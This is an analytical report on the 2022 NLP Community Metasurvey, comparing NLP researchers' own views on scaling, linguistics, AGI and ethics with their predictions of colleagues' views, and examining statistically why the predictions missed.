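# The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey: how researchers mispredicted their colleagues' views

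## How the survey was designed and who answered it

In May and June 2022, a team from New York University and the University of Washington surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. The team asked them whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, and how many of their colleagues would agree. On average, the researchers expected 47% to agree, and 17% did.

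That was one of 32 statements in the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked people for their own views and for predictions of how the community would answer. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), published at the field's main annual conference, reports the results. The 30-point error on scaling was the largest it reports.

### Why ask people to predict their colleagues

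Michael and colleagues use the term "sociological belief" for a belief about what colleagues think. For example, a researcher who believes that language models understand language may also believe that most of the field thinks this is nonsense. The second belief is sociological, and it can be wrong whether or not the first is right. In *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, an email inviting linguists to take part, Michael (2022) promised to expose the difference between "what people think" and "what people think people think."

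*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), the preprint of the conference paper, gives three examples of the harm that false sociological beliefs, or mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think, can do. A young researcher may avoid a topic they consider important because they think the community doesn't value it and reviewers will reject the work. Another may spend time and pages defending a position as provocative when most readers already hold it. A third may build an argument on a premise they wrongly take to be settled. That argument fails with a large part of the audience, and in time the field can split into groups that each reason from their own assumptions.

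These stories are plausible, but Michael and colleagues document no case of a researcher who dropped a topic for this reason. Their questionnaire measured only beliefs, not what people did because of them, so it could not have identified such a case.

There is a stronger case for expecting errors in the first place. Researchers form their picture of the field from colleagues, invited talks, panel discussions and social media, which don't show them the whole field. People tend to associate with others like themselves, and panels and social media amplify people who are already prominent or controversial.

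### The model: philosophers in 2009

Philosophers ran the first survey of this kind. In November 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the online research index PhilPapers, invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments to take a position on 30 questions, such as whether God exists and whether free will is compatible with determinism. Of those invited, 931 (47%) completed the survey. Bourget and Chalmers also ran a companion Metasurvey, which asked people to predict the results. It drew 727 respondents, but they analysed only the predictions of the 216 who were from the 99 departments.

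Their main reason for wanting predictions was an argument about "received wisdom", the views that people in a field may use as premises without defending them. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, think that whether a view has this status more likely depends on "what most people believe most people believe" than on what most people believe. If most philosophers wrongly thought that most philosophers were physicalists (people who hold that the mind is wholly physical), a dualist would have to argue harder than a physicalist to get a hearing, even if most philosophers were dualists.

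They also imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Using the distinction would strengthen her article, but she leaves it out, only because she thinks most of her colleagues reject it. If most of them accept it, she has made her article worse by her own standards for no reason.

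The actual results were similar to the example. The philosophers expected an even split on the analytic–synthetic distinction, but 71% of those who took a side accepted it. They also expected 68% to call aesthetic value subjective, but 46% did. In a short first note, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers wrote that the mean estimates were off by 20% or more for many questions. Their full table supports this only loosely. The estimates missed by more than 20 points on two of the forty answers, by more than 19 on another three, and by 15 or more on eight in all. In the later article, they described errors of "around 15% or worse", which fits the table better. On five of the thirty questions, the average prediction was almost exactly right.

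The philosophers slightly underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with them. On average, they underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4 points.

PhilPapers surveyed philosophers again in 2020, with 100 questions and a much wider population, but did not ask for predictions. Its planning document said a second Metasurvey would be less interesting now that the first results were well known (PhilPapers, 2020). That is a fair reason, but a repeat could have tested whether publishing the true figures makes a profession any better at guessing them. Improving those guesses is much of what Michael and colleagues hoped their own survey would do.

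### Choosing and testing the statements

Michael and colleagues adopted the idea but changed most of the mechanics. They first brainstormed a long list of topics, looking for issues that NLP researchers often discuss and publicly disagree about, especially those on which people seem to see themselves as a brave minority or an obvious majority. The team then voted and kept roughly the top 30.

The team chose the 32 statements by looking for issues where the field's beliefs about its own views were in question, so the list probably contains more misjudged issues than a random selection would. The average error across the list is therefore a poor guide to how well NLP researchers know one another's views in general.

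In February and March 2022, Julian Michael, the first author, ran six pilot rounds with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Some groups worked more on AI ethics and others more on machine learning. After taking the draft survey, each group joined a video call, where Michael asked which questions seemed leading, which ones they had refused to answer and why, and whether anything had made them want to quit halfway. The team rewrote questions and instructions in response.

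The final statements fell into six sections: the state of the field, scale and linguistic theory, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and major risks, language understanding, promising research programs, and ethics. The team deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the community should use. (One further question, on where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, had its own format: respondents picked an area and then ranked the areas by how popular they expected each to be.)

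In the spring of 2022, NLP researchers were paying close attention to large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Much of the argument in the field was about scale, meaning how much programs of the same kind would improve with more computing power and data.

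The optimists took their slogan from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually outperform other methods by a wide margin. If so, researchers waste their time when they build their own knowledge of grammar or cognition into a system, because a more general learner with more data will overtake it. Such built-in assumptions, which steer what a model learns, are called inductive bias.

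Michael and colleagues wrote a strong version of Sutton's lesson into the scaling statement, which was roughly that "established existing techniques", given the computing power and data that could become available this century, will be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. They call this view scaling maximalism. It is much stronger than the view that scaling helps, or even that scaling is the best bet we have. The same section also included opposing statements, that some important problems will need explicit representations of linguistic structure or strong inductive biases designed by experts.

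### From two answers to two percentages

For each statement, respondents chose between "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". There was no neutral option because the team wanted to know which side people were on. The team told anyone with even a slight preference to use one of the weak answers, so "depends, leaning negative" counted as weakly disagreeing. People who could not choose could call the question ill-posed, say that they were insufficiently informed, or prefer not to say. On every statement, fewer than 20% gave one of these three responses, and on three quarters of the statements fewer than 10% did.

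Each section ended with what Michael and colleagues call meta-questions, in which respondents predicted what percentage of the people who took a side would agree or weakly agree with a statement. They chose one of five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. They could skip these questions, but the team encouraged them to give their best guess.

Take the scaling statement, and imagine a respondent who marks "weakly disagree" and then ticks 40–60%. The two answers go into two separate calculations.

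This person marked "weakly disagree", so they count as having taken a side but not as having agreed. Michael and colleagues divide the number who agreed, strongly or weakly, by the number who took a side, and get 17%. Fewer than a fifth of the 327 respondents opted out, so roughly 45 to 55 people agreed.

The tick at 40–60% counts as a prediction of 50%, the midpoint of the bucket. The five buckets count as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the published prediction is the average over everyone who ticked one. Michael and colleagues print the real spread of ticks only as small grey bars, but an invented spread shows how the sum works. Suppose that 15% of respondents tick the lowest bucket, 20% the next, 35% the middle one, 25% the fourth and 5% the highest. Then

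0.15 × 10 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.05 × 90 = 47.

The published figures are therefore 47% predicted support and 17% actual support. The gap, actual minus predicted, is −30 points. A negative gap means that respondents overestimated support.

The buckets are coarse, so they alone can create a gap of a few points between the predicted and true figures. If every respondent had known that the true figure was 17%, all of them would have ticked 0–20%, and the published prediction would have been 10%, the midpoint of that bucket, leaving a gap of 7 points. A gap of 30 points is too large for the buckets alone to explain.

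*The Philosophical Metasurvey* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2009) allowed more precise predictions than the NLP survey. Respondents could enter an exact percentage for every option, including the share of people who would choose none of the main positions. Philosophers greatly underestimated that share, and Bourget and Chalmers had to remove it and rescale the other percentages before they could compare predictions with results. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about people who take a side. Their version was also quicker to fill in (about 20 minutes for the whole survey), and everyone saw the prediction questions as part of the same questionnaire, whereas in 2009 only about 23% of the people who took the philosophers' survey went on to complete the Metasurvey.

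### Who answered

Respondents predicted the views of a target population, which Michael and colleagues defined as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years in the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's principal scholarly society. They told respondents that this came to about 5,650 people, but later counted 6,323.

The NLP team started with a list of names on papers and had to look up email addresses by hand, whereas Bourget and Chalmers had an address for every philosopher they wanted to survey. The team wrote personally to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers. They also advertised the survey on the ACL's membership mailing list, Twitter, Slack channels and the Chinese platform WeChat, and four of them handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They promised to give $10 to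 charity for each of the first 1,000 respondents, who could choose the charity.

The survey received 480 completed responses, 327 of them from people in the target population. All the published results use only those 327, who make up about 5% of that population. The philosophers' main survey had reached 47% of its target population, though their Metasurvey, with 216 respondents, reached only 11%.

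The 327 respondents were not representative of the field. Their makeup differed considerably from that of the ACL's members, a rough stand-in for the target population, according to the ACL's published figures.

| Residence | Survey respondents | ACL members, summer 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Asia and Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| China | 3% | 9% |
| India | 1% | 5% |
| Japan | 0.8% | 5% |

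Michael and colleagues noticed the shortage of Chinese respondents while the survey was still open and tried to fix it, with little success. The sample was 67% men and 25% women, similar to the gender split at an ACL conference in 2017.

Of the respondents, 73% worked or studied in academia and 22% in industry. Faculty and senior managers made up 41%, and 39% of respondents had more than 20 NLP-related publications. Students made up 35% of respondents, compared with 53% of ACL members, though they may well be a smaller share of recently published authors than of ACL members.

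Twitter was where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. About 18% regularly posted there about NLP, and another 58% followed the discussion. Michael and colleagues suspect that this is a large source of bias, but they note that much of the field's public argument took place on Twitter, so its users are at least the right people to ask about impressions formed there. They published the raw percentages without weighting them to match the ACL's membership. Respondents predicted the views of all active authors in the field, but Michael and colleagues could score those predictions only against the answers of the 327 respondents.

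## Where the predictions missed and where they were accurate

Predicted agreement differed from actual agreement by about 12 points on average across the 32 statements. The difference was more than 20 points on five statements and 2 points or less on seven.

The table lists every statement in short form, with the largest gaps first. The figures come from the charts in the conference paper, whose text differs in places. For the two statements about industry, the text gives 74% and 82%, while the charts show 77% and 86%. For expert inductive biases, the text gives a prediction of 31%, while the charts show 37%. The charts are probably right, because Michael and colleagues write that respondents underestimated both industry figures by more than 15 points, which fits 77% but not 74%. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree*, a news report on the survey, repeats the 74% and 82% figures.

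| Statement | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | −30 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% | +29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | +23 |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 64% | 86% | +22 |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | −22 |
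| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | +19 |
| A top-five system of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Private firms have too much influence | 61% | 77% | +16 |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | +16 |
| NLP research has had a good effect on the world | 73% | 89% | +16 |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world | 71% | 87% | +16 |
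| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% | +15 |
| Some important problems will need expert-designed inductive biases | 37% | 51% | +14 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% | +14 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% | +14 |
| Anonymous review justifies restrictions on preprints | 51% | 63% | +12 |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 38% | 50% | +12 |
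| An "NLP winter" will come within 30 years | 51% | 62% | +11 |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% | −11 |
| An "NLP winter" will come within 10 years | 38% | 30% | −8 |
| Models that also learn from images and other data could understand language | 60% | 67% | +7 |
| Most research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 35% | 42% | +7 |
| Building systems to predict psychological characteristics is inherently unethical | 55% | 48% | −7 |
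| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | +6 |
| Most research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track | 37% | 41% | +4 |
| Understanding AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| Models that learn only from text could understand language | 49% | 51% | +2 |
| Releasing easily misused systems is unethical | 57% | 59% | +2 |
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 58% | 60% | +2 |
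| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% | −1 |
| Most research on model architectures is on the wrong track | 38% | 37% | −1 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |

Respondents underestimated support for 24 of the statements and overestimated it for seven. The direction of the error depends partly on how a statement is phrased, because underestimating how many people think the field focuses too much on benchmarks is the same mistake as overestimating how many are content with the current focus. On 25 statements, the average prediction was on the same side of 50% as actual agreement. But the average predictions all lay between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%.

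### The largest gaps

The scaling statement was so strong that someone could expect a great deal from scale and still disagree with it. On a separate question, 57% of those who took a side thought that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step toward AGI.

Respondents also overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale on a milder statement. They expected 58% to say that the field focuses too much on scaling up models, but 72% did. Michael and colleagues note that predictions for the scaling-maximalism statement varied widely, so the average of 47% doesn't mean that respondents all expected an even split.

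The gap for interdisciplinary work was almost as large. Of the respondents who took a side, 82% agreed that NLP researchers should give higher priority to insights and methods from relevant sciences, such as sociolinguistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Only 11% of respondents had predicted agreement in the 80–100% range.

There is less interdisciplinary work than you would expect from the number of people who say they want it. Michael and colleagues suggest that the answers may be partly wishful thinking, because few researchers know how to get useful results from another discipline. The wording may also have made the statement easy to agree with, since it asked for more of one thing without naming anything that should get less.

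Respondents expected 65% to say that the field focuses too much on improving scores on benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare their systems, but 88% did. In their abstract, Michael and colleagues say that the community overestimates its belief in the usefulness of benchmarks. That goes further than the survey statement, since a researcher can find benchmarks useful and still think that the field spends too much effort on them.

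Respondents predicted that 64% of their colleagues would say the most-cited papers of the next ten years were more likely to come from companies than from universities, but 86% did. 77% also thought that private firms had too much influence over the direction of the field, compared with a predicted 61%. Some respondents commented that citations are a poor measure of a paper's value, which would explain how people could hold both views.

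Respondents overestimated support for only two views by more than 20 points. One was scaling maximalism. The other was that better data and more accurate models could, in principle, solve the main ethical challenges of current machine learning systems. Respondents expected 47% to agree with this, and 25% did. On this view, if a face-recognition program makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, the remedy is to cover those groups better in the data. A critic might answer that even a perfectly accurate program could do harm if someone used it for surveillance.

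The gap was smaller, at 19 points, for the statement that most of what the field publishes is of "dubious scientific value", but the average prediction was wrong about which view was in the majority. Respondents expected slightly under half to agree, and two thirds did. It is hard to know how harsh this judgement is, because "dubious" could mean that the questions make no sense and the results are meaningless, or only that many findings are unimportant or don't hold up well, which is a common complaint about other sciences too. Respondents said they were unsure what should count.

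### Linguistics and built-in knowledge

Respondents underestimated support for two of the three statements about what linguistics and related fields might still contribute. One was that solving some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar or a graph of its meaning. The other was that some problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts, such as symbolic systems or a built-in universal grammar. Respondents predicted that under 40% would agree with each statement, but about half did.

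Respondents took these for minority views, but opinion was divided, and the views did not have a clear majority. Michael and colleagues name them as the only two issues that were noticeably more controversial than expected. By the same measure, research on explainable models (models whose workings people can follow) was also more controversial than expected, since respondents predicted that 36% would call most of it misguided and 50% did.

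Researchers could also reject scaling maximalism without believing that linguistic structure was necessary. Only 17% thought that scaling would suffice, and 50% thought that linguistic structure would be necessary, so at least about a third held neither view. Someone in this group might think that the field needs a new learning method that isn't based on linguistics.

A majority did agree with the third statement, that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents expected 42% to agree, and 61% did. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 seemed to them to take little more from cognitive science than rough versions of neurons, attention and tokens, all ideas much older than 50 years.

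In the sample, 65% of women thought linguistic structure was necessary, compared with 42% of men. The predicted 38% was therefore close to the figure for men but far below that for women.

### The middle of the table

Respondents thought better of their field's effects than they expected their colleagues to. In the survey, 89% said NLP research had had a positive effect in the past, and 87% expected it to have one in the future, both 16 points above the predictions. Many of them must also have thought that most published research was dubious, since 67% said so.

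In the survey, 73% of respondents agreed that AI automation could plausibly bring changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The Decoder reported this as 73% seeing a potential problem for society, but the statement was about the scale of the changes, not whether they would be good or bad.

The survey defined an "NLP winter" as funding and job opportunities falling by at least half from their peak. Respondents overestimated how many people expected one within 10 years (38% predicted, 30% actual) and underestimated how many expected one within 30 (51% predicted, 62% actual). Of the 30% who expected an early winter, most agreed only weakly; 7% chose plain "agree". People might expect a winter for very different reasons, such as progress stalling, a few rich companies taking over the work, or the rest of AI absorbing NLP.

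The anonymity question was whether hiding authors' names from reviewers is valuable enough to justify restricting how authors share papers under review. The ACL's conferences had much stricter rules on this than the main machine learning conferences. Respondents expected an even split, but 63% supported restrictions, including 77% of women and 58% of men.

The wording of some statements makes the actual rate of agreement hard to interpret. For example, 48% of respondents agreed that it is inherently unethical to build systems that predict people's psychological characteristics, but several objected that the statement lumped passing emotions together with gender identity and sexual orientation. Others said their answer depended on what information the system would use. One respondent asked, about another statement, whether research "on the wrong track" meant research with the wrong question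 or the wrong solution.

### Where the next advances will come from

In the survey's one ranking question, respondents chose the most likely source of the most influential advances of the next ten years. The options were hardware and data scaling, better machine learning algorithms, data collection and labelling, problem formulation and task design (deciding what systems should do and how to define it), and a write-in answer. Respondents also ranked these five options by how popular they expected each to be.

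Problem formulation came first with 33%, and the other three named areas received 27%, 19% and 18%. Only 12% of respondents had predicted that problem formulation would come first, and on average they ranked it third. According to the preprint by Michael and colleagues, respondents had expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer. As with scaling maximalism, they overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale.

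A fifth of the rankings appear to be in reverse order. They list "other" as the most popular option, although only 3% of respondents gave an answer of their own. Michael and colleagues assumed that these people had numbered the list backwards, and reversed their rankings. The correction is rough because it misses anyone who numbered the list backwards but did not expect "other" to come last. However, the overall trends look the same with and without it.

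### Known controversies

Respondents' predictions were most accurate on some of the survey's most heated subjects. They predicted that 56% would agree that AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 58% did. They correctly predicted that 57% would agree there had been recent progress toward AGI. They also predicted that 49% would agree that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 51% did.

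Michael and colleagues call these issues known controversies because researchers disagree about them and the community as a whole expects that disagreement. Now that the figures are published, researchers can also know that their colleagues are aware of the disagreement. Anyone writing for a broad NLP audience should therefore avoid treating either side as settled. A paper that assumes language models obviously understand language, or that they obviously can't, starts from a premise that about half its readers will reject.

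The whole sample split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language, but views differed by region. In the United States 61% of respondents thought it could, compared with 31% in Europe.

Respondents also accurately predicted how many of their colleagues would find it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They predicted 37%, and the actual figure was 36%. Respondents had different scenarios in mind. Some dismissed the idea because they thought nobody would hand an AI the "big red button", while others thought that a mistake by a system with only a minor advisory role could be disastrous in a tense enough standoff. A few objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and would have agreed with a milder statement. Some respondents (23%) both found such a catastrophe plausible and expected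 NLP's future effect to be good.

An accurate average prediction does not show that a question is a known controversy, because individual predictions can still be far off. The average would be 50% if everyone knew that the field was evenly split, but also if half the respondents thought that 30% agreed and the other half thought that 70% did, in which case nobody would know about the split. On government regulation, the average prediction was only 6 points below the true figure of 41%, but 31% of respondents had chosen 0–20%.

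### Confidence and individual error

At the end of the survey, respondents rated their confidence in their predictions. In the preprint, Michael and colleagues compare those ratings with the mean absolute error, the average distance between a person's predictions and the true figures. The "completely confident" group did worst, with an error of 20.9 points, and the "slightly confident" group did best, with 18.5. The most confident people also skipped more of the predictions, 11% against 5%.

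Only 15 people were completely confident, and their error differed significantly only from the slightly confident group's. This is weak evidence that confident people were worse at predicting, but there is no sign that they were better. Michael and colleagues had considered leaving out less confident respondents' predictions and decided against it after seeing these results.

Even the most accurate group, the slightly confident, missed by 18.5 points on average, if each tick counts as the midpoint of its range. Someone who ticked 40–60% for all 32 statements would have done better, missing by about 17 points, and someone who ticked the correct range every time would have missed by about 5. The average predictions in the table miss by only 12 points because some respondents guessed too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out.

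## Whether the gaps show a real misperception

A gap between predicted and actual agreement can arise even if nobody misperceives the field. People who are unsure give cautious numbers, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. The 327 respondents may differ from the thousands who didn't answer. People may also interpret a strong statement differently when giving their own view than when predicting the views of others.

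Michael and colleagues discuss most of these possibilities but give few numbers for them. The calculations in this section are this report's own and use only the percentages that Michael and colleagues published.

### Cautious guesses

Michael and colleagues note that predictions made under uncertainty may simply regress toward the middle of the range, about 50%. Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) reanalysed a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their country was Muslim, Christian, unemployed and so on. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases.

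Scholars and journalists had often blamed such errors on fear of minorities or on the media. Landy and colleagues think most of the error comes from the way people estimate any proportion. They compare it to estimating the height of an unfamiliar tree species after seeing three exceptionally tall examples. A sensible person would guess that the species is tall, but not quite that tall, because trees in general are shorter and these three may be unusual.

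Their model uses log-odds. For a proportion p, this is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. If someone perceives the true proportion correctly but hedges, their estimate follows

log-odds of estimate = γ × log-odds of truth + (1 − γ) × log-odds of a typical proportion.

The weight γ ranges from 0, where a person gives the same typical figure for everything, to 1, where they report the truth. When Landy and colleagues allowed for this hedging, the root-mean-square error fell from 17 points to 6. They argue that only the remaining error needs an explanation specific to the topic. For example, respondents in all 14 countries overestimated their immigrant population, but in most countries their estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size.

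The same approach works for the NLP survey. The straight line that best fits the 32 pairs of figures is roughly

predicted = 25 + 0.44 × actual,

with a correlation of 0.77. If two statements differed by 10 points in actual support, respondents typically predicted a difference of only 4 or 5. The root-mean-square gap is 14 points before allowing for the line and 7 afterwards.

| Statement | Actual | Predicted | Value on the line | Left over |
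|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much focus on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 64% | +1 |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers | 86% | 64% | 63% | +1 |
| Private firms have too much influence | 77% | 61% | 59% | +2 |
| Too much focus on scale | 72% | 58% | 57% | +1 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | 61% | −8 |
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | 33% | +14 |
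| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | 36% | +11 |
| A top system of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | 52% | −10 |
| Expert-designed inductive biases are necessary | 51% | 37% | 48% | −11 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | 50% | 38% | 47% | −9 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | 47% | −11 |

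The benchmark and industry gaps, both over 20 points, almost disappear after accounting for respondents' general caution in their predictions. Respondents were still wrong about how many colleagues held these views, but that caution is enough to explain their errors, so the benchmark gap doesn't require a separate explanation.

The line is only a rough guide, because the 32 statements are not a random sample and a different list would change it. Statements typically fall about 7 points from the line, so a distance of 9 or 10 is not remarkable by itself. The line may also include some real misperception, if that misperception affected many statements in the same way. The scaling statement pulls the line upward at the low end. A line fitted to the other 31 statements gives 30% for scaling, which leaves 17 points unexplained instead of 14.

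### Errors that caution cannot produce

Half of respondents thought that linguistic structure was necessary, but the average prediction was 38%. Shrinkage toward 50% can't have caused this gap, because the actual figure was already 50%. The same goes for expert-designed inductive biases (51% actual, 37% predicted) and for criticism of explainable models. For the statement about the top systems of 2030, the actual figure was 61% and the prediction was 42%, whereas shrinkage alone would have kept the prediction above 50%.

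No single typical proportion in respondents' minds can explain both errors, even if it was lower than 50%. If it was 35%, for example, a cautious person could adjust 50% down to 38%, but could not arrive at the scaling prediction of 47%, which does not lie between 17% and 35%.

Kardosh and Sklar (2026, *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*) use similar reasoning against the rescaling account, which Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025, *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*) defend. In Kardosh and Sklar's experiments, people saw sets of faces of which 45% were Black and put the share above 50%. Rescaling toward a typical minority share, which is below 50%, could not have raised their estimates above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that rare people stand out and are easier to remember. Scaling maximalists may have stood out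 in the same way in 2022, but nobody has tested this.

Caution also preserves the order of the statements by popularity, as long as people are about equally cautious on each one. The scaling statement had the least support of all 32, yet respondents expected ten others to be less popular, including all three about linguistics and inductive bias. *The accuracy of gist (2025)*, an article on public awareness of attitude change, questions whether large errors in exact percentages show that people misjudge public opinion. The correlation of 0.77 suggests that NLP researchers had the gist for most statements, though they had the relative popularity of scaling and linguistics backwards.

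Taken alone, the scaling gap is weaker evidence of a misperception than its size suggests. A prediction of 47% is close to what people would guess if they had no idea, and respondents may have been unusually unsure about this statement. Their predictions varied widely, which could mean either that they did not know or that some thought the view was rare and others thought it was common. The comparison with linguistics is better evidence of a misperception.

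Accurate predictions near 50% may not show that respondents knew their colleagues' views. The polling company YouGov notes that rescaling, in which people shift uncertain estimates toward the middle, makes estimates most accurate for groups close to half the population. Respondents who predicted an even split on whether text-only models could understand language may have known about the split or may just have been cautious.

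The ranking question offers a check that doesn't depend on predicted percentages. Only 12% of respondents predicted that problem formulation, the most popular answer, would come first, compared with about 20% if they had ordered the five options at random. The comparison is rough, since a fifth of the rankings seem to have been in reverse order.

### A habit of agreeing

Survey respondents sometimes agree with a statement mainly because the survey presents it. If they don't expect their colleagues to do the same, actual agreement will exceed predicted agreement. Most of the results fit this pattern. Respondents underestimated support for 24 of the 32 statements, and actual agreement was on average 6.9 points higher than predicted across all 32.

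Cautious predictions could account for most of that difference. Average support was 57%, so predictions that shrank toward 50% at the rate of the fitted line would average about 4 points too low. A habit of agreeing, or anything else that raised agreement on all the questions, could account for the remaining 3 points or so.

The usual way to measure people's tendency to agree with statements is to show some people a statement and others its opposite. Michael and colleagues decided against this because it would have complicated the analysis. They also argue that people who would attack a claim would not always defend its negation. This is a reasonable point, but without such a test we don't know how strong the tendency was in this survey.

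The habit can't explain the scaling gap. It would have raised measured support for scaling maximalism, so true support would be below 17% and the error even larger. The habit could explain part of the linguistics gaps. If it added the full 6.9 points to agreement with each statement, correcting for it would cut the gap on linguistic structure from 12 points to about 5, and the gap on the systems of 2030 from 19 to about 12.

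### The people who did not answer

Only 5% of the field answered, and most of those were academics. Of the academics, 82% said private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Michael and colleagues suspect that some of the gap between predicted and actual answers arose because people assumed more of the other respondents would be from industry. They can't check this because they didn't ask anyone to predict the sample's makeup.

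It is possible to work out how large industry's share would have to be. If each sector's respondents were typical of their sector, the predicted 61% would be correct only in a field that was almost nine-tenths industry:

0.125 × 82 + 0.875 × 58 = 61.

No mix of academic and industry respondents would bring support for more interdisciplinary work down to the predicted 53%, since 85% of those in academia and 68% of those in industry wanted more of it.

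Michael and colleagues give no figures by sector for scaling maximalism. For the predicted 47% to be true of the whole field, about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have to agree, compared with 17% of those who did. That 32-point difference is slightly wider than the largest demographic split they report, which is 30 points between the United States and Europe on whether text-only models could understand language.

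Asia is the most obvious place to look for missing scaling maximalists, since its researchers were so underrepresented. Asia and the Pacific account for 26% of the ACL's membership. If they make up the same share of the field and every researcher there is a scaling maximalist, total support would still be only about 40%, assuming researchers elsewhere resemble the respondents.

Twitter seems a less serious problem for the answers themselves than it first appears. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their answers, and none involves Twitter use or the scaling statement. The weakest of the ten is only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so heavy and light Twitter users can't have differed very much on any statement. This doesn't rule out differences between people who take surveys like this one and people who ignore them.

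Michael and colleagues left the answers unweighted because they had no reliable figures for the target population and only about 26 respondents lived in Asia or the Pacific. Weighting those few people more heavily would mostly have amplified noise, and they may not have been typical of their region. The decision seems right, but the 17% therefore describes the respondents and is only a loose estimate for the field.

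### Men's and women's answers

The clearest sign that respondents had only part of the field in mind is that their predictions were closer to men's answers than to women's. Michael and colleagues point this out for predictions about linguistics and inductive bias, and it is also true of the other five statements for which they give both figures.

| Statement | Predicted | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
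| Linguistic structure is necessary | 38% | 42% | 65% |
| Expert-designed inductive biases are necessary | 37% | 49% | 62% |
| A top system of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Anonymous review justifies restrictions on preprints | 51% | 58% | 77% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| Text-only models could understand language | 49% | 58% | 37% |
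| Releasing easily misused systems is unethical | 57% | 53% | 74% |
| Carbon footprint should be a major concern | 58% | 51% | 78% |

Men outnumbered women in the sample by more than two to one, so even a perfect prediction would be closer to the men's figure than to the women's. But on the first five statements, the men's figure falls between the women's figure and the prediction, so no mix of these men and women could produce the predicted result.

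On linguistic structure, respondents may have predicted men's views about correctly but overlooked women's. The other two statements about linguistics and inductive bias still have gaps of 12 and 15 points among men alone, though the differences between men and women on these were not statistically significant.

### Wording and signalling

The scaling statement is so strong that it is easy to reject. Even someone who expects scaling to solve everything has to disagree if they think researchers must first invent a new kind of model. The statements about linguistic structure and inductive biases are easier to accept because they only have to be true for "some important" problems.

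People may pay more attention to the details of a statement when they give their own view than when they predict other people's. When predicting, some may have pictured a "scaling camp" and guessed its size. The form repeated every statement in full, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's statements are strongly worded and use vague terms such as "plausible", which can mean anything from possible to likely. They also think that some answers are partly signals. A respondent may agree with a statement because it seems worth asserting against the received wisdom, or because it sounds like their camp's slogan. They argue that these problems "should apply equally to the meta-questions", so comparing answers with predictions is still fair.

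The defence works if people read a statement the same way when giving their own view as when predicting their colleagues' views. Someone who takes "plausible" to mean "possible", for example, would then also predict how many colleagues find the thing possible. The defence fails if people read the words closely for themselves and loosely for others. Signalling raises another difficulty, because what people believe about the field can affect their own answers. A researcher who thinks half the field has too much faith in scale has more reason to object strongly, and the mistaken prediction then helps widen the gap.

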